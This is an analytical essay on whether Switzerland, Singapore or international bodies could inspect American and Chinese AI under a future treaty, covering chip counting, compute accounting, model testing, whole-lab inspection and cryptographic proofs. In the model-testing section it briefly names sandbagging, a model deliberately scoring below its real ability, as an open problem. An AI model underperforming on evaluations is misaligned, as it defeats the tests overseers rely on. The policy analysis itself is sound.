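# Could Switzerland, Singapore or other neutral states inspect American and Chinese AI?

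## What a neutral inspector would have to check

Verifying an agreement between states means checking, by agreed methods, whether each party has done what it promised. The United States and China have no agreement that limits how either develops artificial intelligence, but researchers have begun to draft such agreements, and the two governments now talk to each other about AI risks. If they ever reach a binding agreement, someone will have to verify compliance. One proposal is to give all or part of this work to small states outside the rivalry, most often Switzerland and Singapore.

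A neutral state, such as Switzerland, commits itself by law or declared policy to stay out of other states' wars and military alliances. A non-aligned state, such as Singapore, joins neither rival's alliance but claims no legal neutrality, so it can lean towards one side on a given matter without breaking any commitment. Because both terms concern wars and alliances, a country can satisfy either and still take sides on chip exports or join Pax Silica, the US-led grouping for securing the supply chains behind AI.

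### What the two powers could promise

What an inspector would have to check depends on what the states have agreed to do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for AI emergencies, and regulating AI by shared rules. They think pooling can be verified today, because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody misuses the pool. They think transfers can be verified today too, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. Rules about what data centres may compute cannot be verified today, in their view, but could be after five years of serious effort. Their answer for emergency detection after the same five years is "maybe", and they expect limited verification at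 best for AI-enabled weapons.

Most of the argument about neutral inspectors concerns the rules for data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research until development can go ahead safely. A milder deal might only require each frontier developer (a company or institute that trains the most capable models) to run certain safety tests and report the results.

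Someone has to turn the promise into a claim that an outsider can check. An inspector could check "no training run on our territory will exceed this many operations", but not "we will develop AI responsibly". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary ways to check such claims, through oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others.

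Nearly all the proposals start from computing hardware ("compute"). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the practical reasons: frontier models need huge amounts of compute, the machines sit in large buildings, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A chip is also easier to locate than an algorithm or a dataset, which anyone can copy.

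Evidence of compliance also tends to reveal things the inspected state wants to hide. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is much more severe for some inspection tasks than for others.

### Five tasks, and what each exposes

Counting chips is the simplest check. Each government declares its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors count the chips and install security cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if inspectors had physical access to the buildings. Counting would expose few secrets, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a data centre's location and computing capacity alone can reveal strategically sensitive information. An intelligence agency, for example, would understandably not want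 foreigners counting its processors.

In a less intrusive version, each chip reports its own location by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and servers around the world. This reveals only a rough position, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its reports, can fake that position.

A count also covers only what a government has declared. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain from the factory onwards. Smuggling defeats this tracking. Developers can also get around it by renting capacity in another country, so the count has to extend beyond the United States and China.

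Inspectors could know where the chips are and still know little about what they did. To confirm what a training run used, they would rely on "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day period. If inspectors have verified 20 million of them, 1.6 million remain unexplained, so the site cannot have hosted a forbidden run that needs 5 million.

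Ten such sites, however, together leave 16 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for three forbidden runs if a developer can spread the training across buildings. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it can, with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster that could contribute to a large covert run. So inspectors would have to watch fairly small sites as well, and the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country would have to total less than one forbidden run requires. The threshold would also have to be lowered over time, because as algorithms improve, the same number of chip-hours yields a more capable model.

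The most direct way for inspectors to verify the register is to re-run part of a declared workload and see whether the result matches. They would need the developer's code and data, which are among the most valuable things it owns. The re-run would therefore have to happen in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Less intrusive methods exist in theory. Power consumption gives some indication of what chips are doing, though it is probably not reliable against a state that wants to mislead inspectors. Another idea is to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow link is enough for inference (running a finished model to produce text) but not for distributed training, and inspectors would need to see only the hardware, not the code.

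A more ambitious scheme attaches a tamper-proof processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared workload. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Given this disagreement, it would be rash to design an inspectorate around the device before someone has built it and let both sides try to defeat it.

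Testing what a model can do is a different kind of job. The inspector must make sure that the model being tested is the one in use, rather than a less capable version, and that the test measures its abilities. Both sides must also be able to keep their secrets. The developer needs to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. If the developer sees the inspector's test questions in advance, it can train the model for them, so those must stay secret too.

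A trusted execution environment is a sealed region of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. In principle, it could protect both sides' secrets by letting each learn only the final score. It could also confirm that the weights being tested match those in deployment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state, as does the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

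Even if the sealing were perfect, the inspector would still have to rely on tests, and the science of testing AI models is young. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model scores below its real ability, among the open problems. Seeing a model do something dangerous in a test proves that it can, but not seeing it is weaker evidence that it can't.

Some violations leave no trace in hardware, such as skipping a required safety test or quietly starting a project under another name. To detect them, the inspector needs to read the developer's logs and talk to its staff, preferably without a manager in the room. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedent, to work well for checking a wide range of claims. Cryptographic audit trails can make the logs harder to falsify.

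This kind of inspection inside developers protects secrets less than any of the other tasks, because the inspector sees the material directly, with no sealed chip in between. Someone who reads a year of research logs learns which ideas worked and which failed, and keeps that knowledge after leaving. Staff also run a risk, and an engineer who describes sensitive work to a foreign official would probably need explicit legal protection in both China and the United States.

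An inspector would also have to investigate discrepancies. Three hundred chips might be missing from a site, with the operator saying that they failed and were scrapped, or a log might have a nine-day gap that the operator blames on an outage. To check these explanations, the inspector would need more than routine access, such as a return visit at short notice, purchase records and perhaps entry to an undeclared building. No one can say beforehand which secrets this will expose, because no one knows where the investigation will lead. The accusing state may also have to reveal what its intelligence services can see, if its suspicion rests on satellite images or intercepts.

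Harack and colleagues note that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it ran a particular workload, but to show that it ran no secret one anywhere, it has to account for everything. Measurement will not always settle the matter, so at some point a person or panel has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

Governments may also refuse checks that intrusive. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this to the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, which failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only what both sides are willing to let inspectors count.

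### Inspector, laboratory, host, referee

To ask whether Switzerland or Singapore could "inspect" AI is to run together four roles that make quite different demands.

A third state acting as inspector selects the inspectors, pays them and takes responsibility for their work. They enter the data centres and developers' offices, count equipment, read records, interview staff and sign a report. This role needs the most staff and brings them closest to the secrets.

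When a neutral state acts as a testing laboratory, its experts stay at home and examine material sent to them, such as a model inside a sealed computer, part of a workload to re-run, or a chip to check for tampering. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) similarly accredits national laboratories, called designated laboratories, to analyse its samples. For AI, the laboratory might be a neutral data centre. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the parties jointly build the centre and physically secure it themselves. A small state that hosted such a centre would contribute land, electricity and law more than expertise, and trust would depend largely on the parties' own guards.

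A host provides a headquarters, visas and legal immunities for an organisation whose staff do the inspecting, as Austria does for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The host's own officials don't need to see any logs. A chair or referee handles anomalies by convening the parties, hearing the evidence, and either ruling on it or declaring it insufficient. This role requires a handful of respected people, who would face most of the anger when a ruling went against a great power.

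One state could hold several of these roles, or different states could divide them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware-based checks particularly attractive where it is hard to identify a third party that everyone trusts. If such checks ever work, fewer inspectors will need to visit the sites, but somebody will still have to certify the devices and rule on unusual readings.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

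As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly accepted inspection of its AI, by a neutral state or by anyone else.

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces it to the Beijing summit of May 2026 and names access and verification among the concerns that could upset it. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first AI dialogue took place in September. At Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a further dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz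 (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An incident channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but it gives neither a right to inspect. That weekend, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was speaking of sharing with China in general, not of inspection, but inspectors probably could not do most of the tasks above without some opening up.

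Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention limits, tests or inspectors. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

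A day later, back at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The most concrete item came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to a Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The only substantive AI commitment that the two leaders are said to have made would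 be difficult for inspectors, because it is close to the weapons category, where Harack and colleagues see the least hope of verification.

Days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. His view fits what Trump said in September.

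It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place, since neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session. The US and Chinese militaries held working-group meetings that month on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where, according to AsiaOne, they are likely to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce.

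## The case for inspectors from neutral states

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of Switzerland's National Council (the lower house of parliament), proposes that the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) become an independent testing body for AI models whose findings are recognized internationally. He made the proposal in *Parldigi direkt*, a monthly column by politicians and digital-policy campaigners (Andrey, 2026).

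He points out that AI companies today largely test their own models. He thinks rules will not hold without trust, and that trust requires independent measurement. The United States has capital and an appetite for risk, while China has scale and a government that orders wide adoption. He thinks Switzerland has the trustworthiness and long tradition of precision that both countries lack.

Andrey's proposals draw on institutions that already operate in Switzerland. The NTC would do for AI what the Spiez Laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. Geneva would be where governments negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI, as Basel has been for the biggest banks for over fifty years. A decentralised "AI CERN", named after the physics laboratory in Geneva, would develop AI jointly. Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model, Apertus, and its supercomputer, Alps.

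The NTC would therefore be a testing laboratory and Geneva would be a host. The AI CERN would pool resources, which Harack and colleagues think is a kind of cooperation that governments can verify today. None of these arrangements would send Swiss officials into an American or Chinese data centre. Even the Basel comparison does not support sending them, because Basel's committee writes standards that national supervisors apply to their own banks.

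Andrey is also mainly concerned with independence from companies. An inspector of American and Chinese AI would need independence from governments as well, which is harder to establish. Beijing could accept that a Swiss laboratory is independent of OpenAI and still suspect it of favouring Washington.

### The motions in the Swiss parliament

In October 2026, Andrey and other National Council members from all six parliamentary groups called on the government to aim higher at the AI summit that Geneva will host on 21 and 22 June 2027. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* gives their motion a German title that means roughly "Shaping international AI safety with a Swiss claim to leadership". They argued that being a good host is not enough. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, they want the summit to aim for verifiable results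 instead of non-binding declarations of intent. "Verifiable" here describes the summit's results and doesn't mean that Switzerland should verify anyone's AI.

Their detailed demands come closer to that. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, they want the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They also want it to support an international network that would ensure shared safety standards and "independent evaluation and verification", and to strengthen Swiss initiatives for technical infrastructure.

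A Swiss testing institute would fit into such a network, but the demand doesn't specify who would verify whom. The network could also consist of national institutes that each test the models made in their own country, with an American institute checking American developers and a Chinese institute checking Chinese ones.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, is willing to accept the motions. It gave no reasons, so it is unclear how much of the verification work it thinks Switzerland should do. Andrey thinks the government hesitated about the idea at first and then became keen on it. The National Council votes next, and the motions would bind the government only if the upper house also agreed.

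Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the summit, has so far argued for much lighter oversight. Watson reports that he thinks strict rules would hold back innovation and that companies should carry much of the responsibility. He would like the industry to introduce a system that certifies companies for good practice. If the industry also ran that system, it would be close to the self-testing that Andrey objects to.

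### What Switzerland officially wants from Geneva

The government's stated aims for the summit do not include an inspection role. The fullest list is in a paper that the communications and foreign ministries wrote for the cabinet in June 2025, included in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). The ministries wanted to show off Swiss AI research and business, build bridges between the great powers, strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations, promote AI as a public good that serves international law, and encourage Swiss firms and public bodies to use AI.

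This was partly defensive, as the ministries worried that UN headquarters would pull digital policy towards New York and that cities in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe would attract organisations that might otherwise choose Geneva. They mentioned neutrality, credibility and humanitarian tradition as things Switzerland brings to the discussion of AI, but did not suggest using that neutrality to check whether anyone keeps an agreement.

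By August 2026, the Federal Council had chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva AI summit, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. It had also chosen two main strands: AI as a driver of innovation and prosperity, and what it takes to develop and use AI responsibly. The government hopes for partnerships and joint initiatives that outlast the summit. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, to oversee the preparations. In September, Rösti said the main aim was to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, followed by progress in international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*.

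Swiss officials are modest about their influence. Rösti said in July that Switzerland, as a neutral mediator, could give good advice, but that the United States would not wait for Switzerland and then follow its recommendations. cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* reports that he also put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI capacity at about 90% and said he would regret it if the risks of AI dominated the end of the summit. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who presented the plans in Delhi in February, promised even less. "We will only be the facilitators trying to build bridges," he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

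The aim of attracting AI companies could even hinder inspection, because a government that wants those companies to open offices in Zurich or Geneva has a reason not to accuse them of cheating. Funding raises a similar problem. The ministries planned to cover about 2 million francs of the summit's cost from savings elsewhere in the administration or from outside contributors, including private companies. Such sponsorship is normal for a conference, and PCtipp reports that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda. But an inspectorate could hardly take money from the companies it inspects, even with the same promise.

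### Singapore's claim

Singapore has already brought American and Chinese AI researchers together. At a meeting there in April 2025, they and researchers from other countries set out to agree on which safety problems most needed work. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025), sorts the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

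Will Knight reported in WIRED's *Singapore's Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide* (2025) that the meeting drew researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, MIT and Stanford. Academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended, as did experts from government-backed AI safety institutes in several countries, including the US and China.

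Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to convene the meeting, told Knight that Singapore is one of the few countries that "gets along well with both East and West". He added that Singapore knows it won't build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) but will have to live with what others build, so it has a strong interest in getting the likely builders to talk to each other. That interest matters more for inspection than friendliness does. Much the same argument applies to Switzerland.

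Still, the people who came to Singapore were discussing research priorities. A developer can agree that the world needs better tests for dangerous abilities without sharing its weights or logs. The meeting is good evidence that American and Chinese experts will accept an invitation from Singapore, but much weaker evidence that their governments would let Singaporean officials into a data centre.

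### Good hosts and good inspectors

Switzerland has a similar record. Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, after competing with New York for it. *Geneva as a stage*, published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, calls the country's reputation for fair and inclusive processes a strategic advantage and says Switzerland prefers consensus to power politics.

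These are excellent qualities in a convener, whose job is to keep all parties talking. A sensible convener picks subjects on which the parties' views are already fairly close. *Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, a post from the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, recommends this approach for Geneva. It proposes that Switzerland bring together the officials who enforce technology laws in different countries, starting with topics such as protecting children online.

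An inspector sometimes has to make an adverse finding (a report that a party has broken its commitment), even if that party walks out in response. If 3,000 chips are missing from a declared site and the explanation doesn't hold up, the inspector must report this plainly rather than look for wording that everyone can accept. A state that has built its diplomacy on consensus might find this difficult, especially if it hopes to host the next round of talks, because it could lose both that role and the goodwill of a great power.

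Some of a neutral state's reputation for hosting talks would carry over to inspections. An inspected state is more likely to explain a nine-day gap in its logs to an inspector it expects to listen. And if both governments already trust a country to run a meeting, they are at least willing to talk to it, which is true of few other countries.

### Why rivals might admit a third party

Neither Andrey nor Tegmark proposes that Swiss or Singaporean officials inspect American and Chinese developers, but the argument for it extends their points. Each power expects the other's inspectors to spy. Inspectors from a country outside the rivalry have less reason to, so both powers can risk showing them more. If those inspectors report a violation, the accused government will also find it harder to dismiss the finding as its rival's propaganda.

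The fear of spying is well founded. A Chinese engineer who inspected an American developer's research logs would take what she learned back to China, and an American inspector in Hangzhou could likewise take knowledge home. Trump's reluctance to open leading American AI to inspection is consistent with this fear.

A third party is less certain to reduce this fear enough. The best reason to think it would is that a secret is worth less to a country that can't use it. A Chinese developer with enough chips could use an American training method within weeks. Singapore has no plans to compete at that level, if Tegmark is right, and Switzerland's own minister concedes that his country has little weight compared with the two powers. Andrey's AI CERN would weaken this argument a little, because a country that helps build advanced models has more use for other people's methods.

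Even a country that has no use for a secret could share it with a friendly government or have it stolen. A neutral inspectorate would hold sensitive material from both the United States and China, making it an obvious target for their intelligence services. The case for neutral inspectors depends on the neutral state being both willing and able to keep what it learns to itself. That is a reasonable hope, but no country has yet done this for rival AI developers.

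The third party also has to be safer than no inspection at all, so being safer than the rival's inspectors may not be enough. Suppose American officials were certain that Chinese inspectors would report everything they saw to Beijing, and thought there was a one-in-five chance that the same secrets would leak through Swiss inspectors. The Swiss would be much safer, but if the secrets included the methods behind a lead of a year or more, Washington might still find the risk too high and refuse the agreement.

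How much neutrality helps therefore depends on the task. Inspectors who only count chips see few secrets, so their nationality matters less. It matters a great deal if they read logs and interview engineers, though a single leak from that work would also do the most damage. Andrey's laboratory falls in between. A developer could send it a model in a sealed computer, but would have to trust the Swiss as well as the seal.

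The claim that neutral inspectors' findings are harder to dismiss also rests more on reasoning than on evidence. If American inspectors found hidden chips in China, Beijing could say that Washington had invented them as a pretext for tighter export controls, and many other governments might believe it. A Swiss team would have no such obvious motive. Beijing could still look for other grounds to dismiss its findings, such as where the inspectors had trained or which power Switzerland trades with more.

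Even if the report did not persuade Beijing, it could persuade governments that had not yet taken a side, and their reaction might do serious harm to a country that cheated. A neutral inspector could also help a country show that it had kept its promise. Sceptics in the US Congress would probably be readier to believe a Swiss report that China had complied than a declaration from the Chinese government.

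## The case for mutual inspection or an international staff

The same sceptics in Congress would probably believe an American inspector more readily than a Swiss one. Under mutual inspection, each party's own nationals inspect the other party, so Washington would hear about Chinese developers from people it had chosen and paid. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, propose a form of mutual inspection they call "whole-lab inspection".

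### Rivals inside each other's developers

The United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's frontier AI developers. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see as much as the company's head of security does, but could not start, stop or change anything.

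The proposal needs no new technology, because developers already keep most of these records. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments. Inspectors could have AI agents search this material and flag possible violations for a person to review. If the company's own agents did the searching, which Choussat and Khoja allow, the inspectors would need a way to check that it was done honestly.

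With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips. If the two countries banned AI systems from doing AI research without human direction, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing power and find out what each was for. They would also check how long agents worked unsupervised and how much computing power the company used to run models for its own purposes. The two countries might also limit post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. Inspectors would then measure how much a model had improved and look at which skills the training data was meant to teach.

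To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would also track chips through the supply chain, using the leading producers' production and sales records, and check satellite images and electricity use. This should catch large projects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. They are unsure whether the services could find one with the power of 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, also uses the 10,000 figure but cautions that it comes from a single analysis.

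### Would the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja think a rival can already get most of what an inspector would see. AI researchers change employers often, publish their work and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. Even if developers stopped this, a foreign government could bribe or coerce an employee, break in through networking software, or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway, so inspection would reveal little more.

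In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix this security problem before they train more powerful models. That would weaken Choussat and Khoja's argument, because the better a developer protects its secrets, the more a rival could learn from an inspector that it couldn't learn otherwise.

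Reading the logs would also reveal more than stealing a model, because a thief who copies the weights gets one finished model without the record of what worked and what failed or an engineer to explain it. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information during verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Choussat and Khoja are therefore probably too optimistic about the logs. A slowdown would make some secrets less useful while it lasted, though, because neither country could use a stolen method in a forbidden training run until one of them withdrew.

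Much of the case for neutral inspectors depends on whether AI developers can keep their secrets. If secrets leak as freely as Choussat and Khoja think, a Swiss inspector's weaker motive to spy matters little, and Washington might as well send Americans. If developers can keep their secrets, a Chinese inspector at OpenAI is probably unacceptable, and a Swiss one looks much better.

Whole-lab inspection would also give foreigners access that many officials and experts lack at home. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In China, many of the best-qualified experts work at institutes that have no power to demand a company's logs. Choussat and Khoja expect that a political shock could lead a government to impose inspections at home first and then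 offer them to its rival. Such inspections would go far beyond the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September.

### The missile factory at Votkinsk

Rivals have admitted each other's inspectors before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, so mutual inspection can survive major political upheaval.

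However, Scher and colleagues note that the treaty let the inspectors at Votkinsk weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them, but not enter the factory. Checking vehicles at the gate works for objects as large as missiles, but a banned training run can take place entirely inside a building, and the finished model could be carried out on a disk.

Inspectors outside a data centre could still pick up some clues, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, devices on the chips or people inside. Choussat and Khoja also cite the later inspections in which Russians and Americans entered each other's bases and counted warheads. Those inspections are a good precedent for counting chips but a weaker one for reading a company's research logs, because the logs could teach inspectors how to build better AI, whereas counting warheads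 doesn't teach them how to build better warheads.

### What arms treaties have used

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied treaty compliance mechanisms using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish three kinds of inspector: the parties' own, those of a new organisation that the treaty creates, and those of an existing organisation.

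In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors and 4.9% used an organisation's. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of the mechanisms used an organisation's inspectors. If every mechanism belongs to one group or the other, these percentages fit only a split of 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which used an organisation's inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of which did.

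The bilateral treaties also relied on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensors. All ten clauses that forbid interference with these sensors are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on hiding things from them. Two rivals that sign an arms treaty have normally used their own inspectors and satellites to check each other. A bilateral AI agreement between the United States and China that used other inspectors would therefore be unusual.

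The counts are much weaker evidence of whether those other inspectors would work. They record what negotiators chose, not how often inspectors caught cheating. They also leave out every treaty that failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors, and a neutral might have been most useful in those cases. The 61 bilateral mechanisms were not all separate decisions, either. Several of the best-known treaties among them, including the one that provided for inspections at Votkinsk, were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% partly reflects the habits of two governments.

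It is also unclear which group a US-China deal belongs to. The promise would be bilateral, but the chip count would have to extend to other countries. Even then, 47.4% is only a moderate precedent for using an organisation's inspectors.

Most importantly for Switzerland and Singapore, the study has no category for inspectors from a state outside the treaty, so its figures can't show how often such inspection has happened or how well it went. The best-known example, the neutral commission that supervised the Korean armistice, dates from 1953, before the data begin.

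### An inspectorate that belongs to no state

An international inspectorate employs its own inspectors, who answer to the organisation whatever their nationality. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for AI, modelled on the OPCW, rather than giving the work to the nuclear agency.

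Supporters of an international staff argue that two countries can inspect each other, but that hundreds of separate mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate. A shared staff solves this problem, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Easier coordination matters little while only two countries are involved, but findings that are harder to dismiss would be valuable from the first day. Supporters of neutral states hope to get the same benefit from Switzerland.

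The proposed organisation would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when something looked wrong or a member asked. This fits past practice, since organisations have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors have.

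Many treaties allow a member to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a site where it suspects cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand one when a great power backs the suspect. In a US-China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power. They therefore propose that unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

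Such an automatic rule would protect whoever applies it. Beijing can punish a small country for accusing it, but would find it harder to punish anyone for applying a rule that Beijing had accepted. A Swiss inspectorate could use the same rule, so this is an argument for automatic triggers more than for an international staff. With either kind of inspectorate, someone would still have to decide which readings count as unusual and whether an innocent explanation is good enough.

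Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with weapons fails in some respects. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors must judge whether an ability is dangerous. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. An inspection organisation would also struggle to match AI developers' pay. A neutral state would have all these problems too. The study does not cover whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty.

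### When devices carry the evidence

A sealed chip that reveals only a test score is one example of technical proof. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that the United States and China could use the same principle to check each other's compliance with a treaty. For instance, an agreed program might add up the operations in a training run and report only whether the total was below the treaty's limit.

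The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also favours replicable tests by third parties, though "third parties" may mean people independent of the developer rather than people from a third country.

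Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Americans and Chinese, treat proof as a complement to oversight and infrastructure. Whole-lab inspection is oversight, because people examine sites and records. The program that reports only a total is a form of proof. Infrastructure would include equipment in or around a data centre that records what the chips are doing. A country could therefore accept inspectors at the entrance to a data centre and rely on devices to monitor what happens inside.

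Their abstract refers to research and development that both sides trust, and to finding arrangements acceptable to both, but it does not mention third states. A neutral laboratory could be one such arrangement, but so could a joint team of American and Chinese engineers.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the work of Harack and colleagues, says that recent Nvidia chips already allow this kind of check on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. Checking the most sensitive ones would need serious investment in data-centre security, and a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort.

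Two companies are building early versions of verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which taps the network cables of a rack of Nvidia chips to help re-run and check declared work. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its devices, control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if governments buy such equipment, so the attackers' reports are better evidence than the companies' confidence.

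Better measuring devices would make the inspector's nationality less important, because a meter gives a Swiss inspector and a Chinese one the same reading. But somebody has to design, build and install the meter, and certify that nobody has tampered with it. China and the United States would each suspect a hidden flaw in a device made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides must trust, which could reduce this problem.

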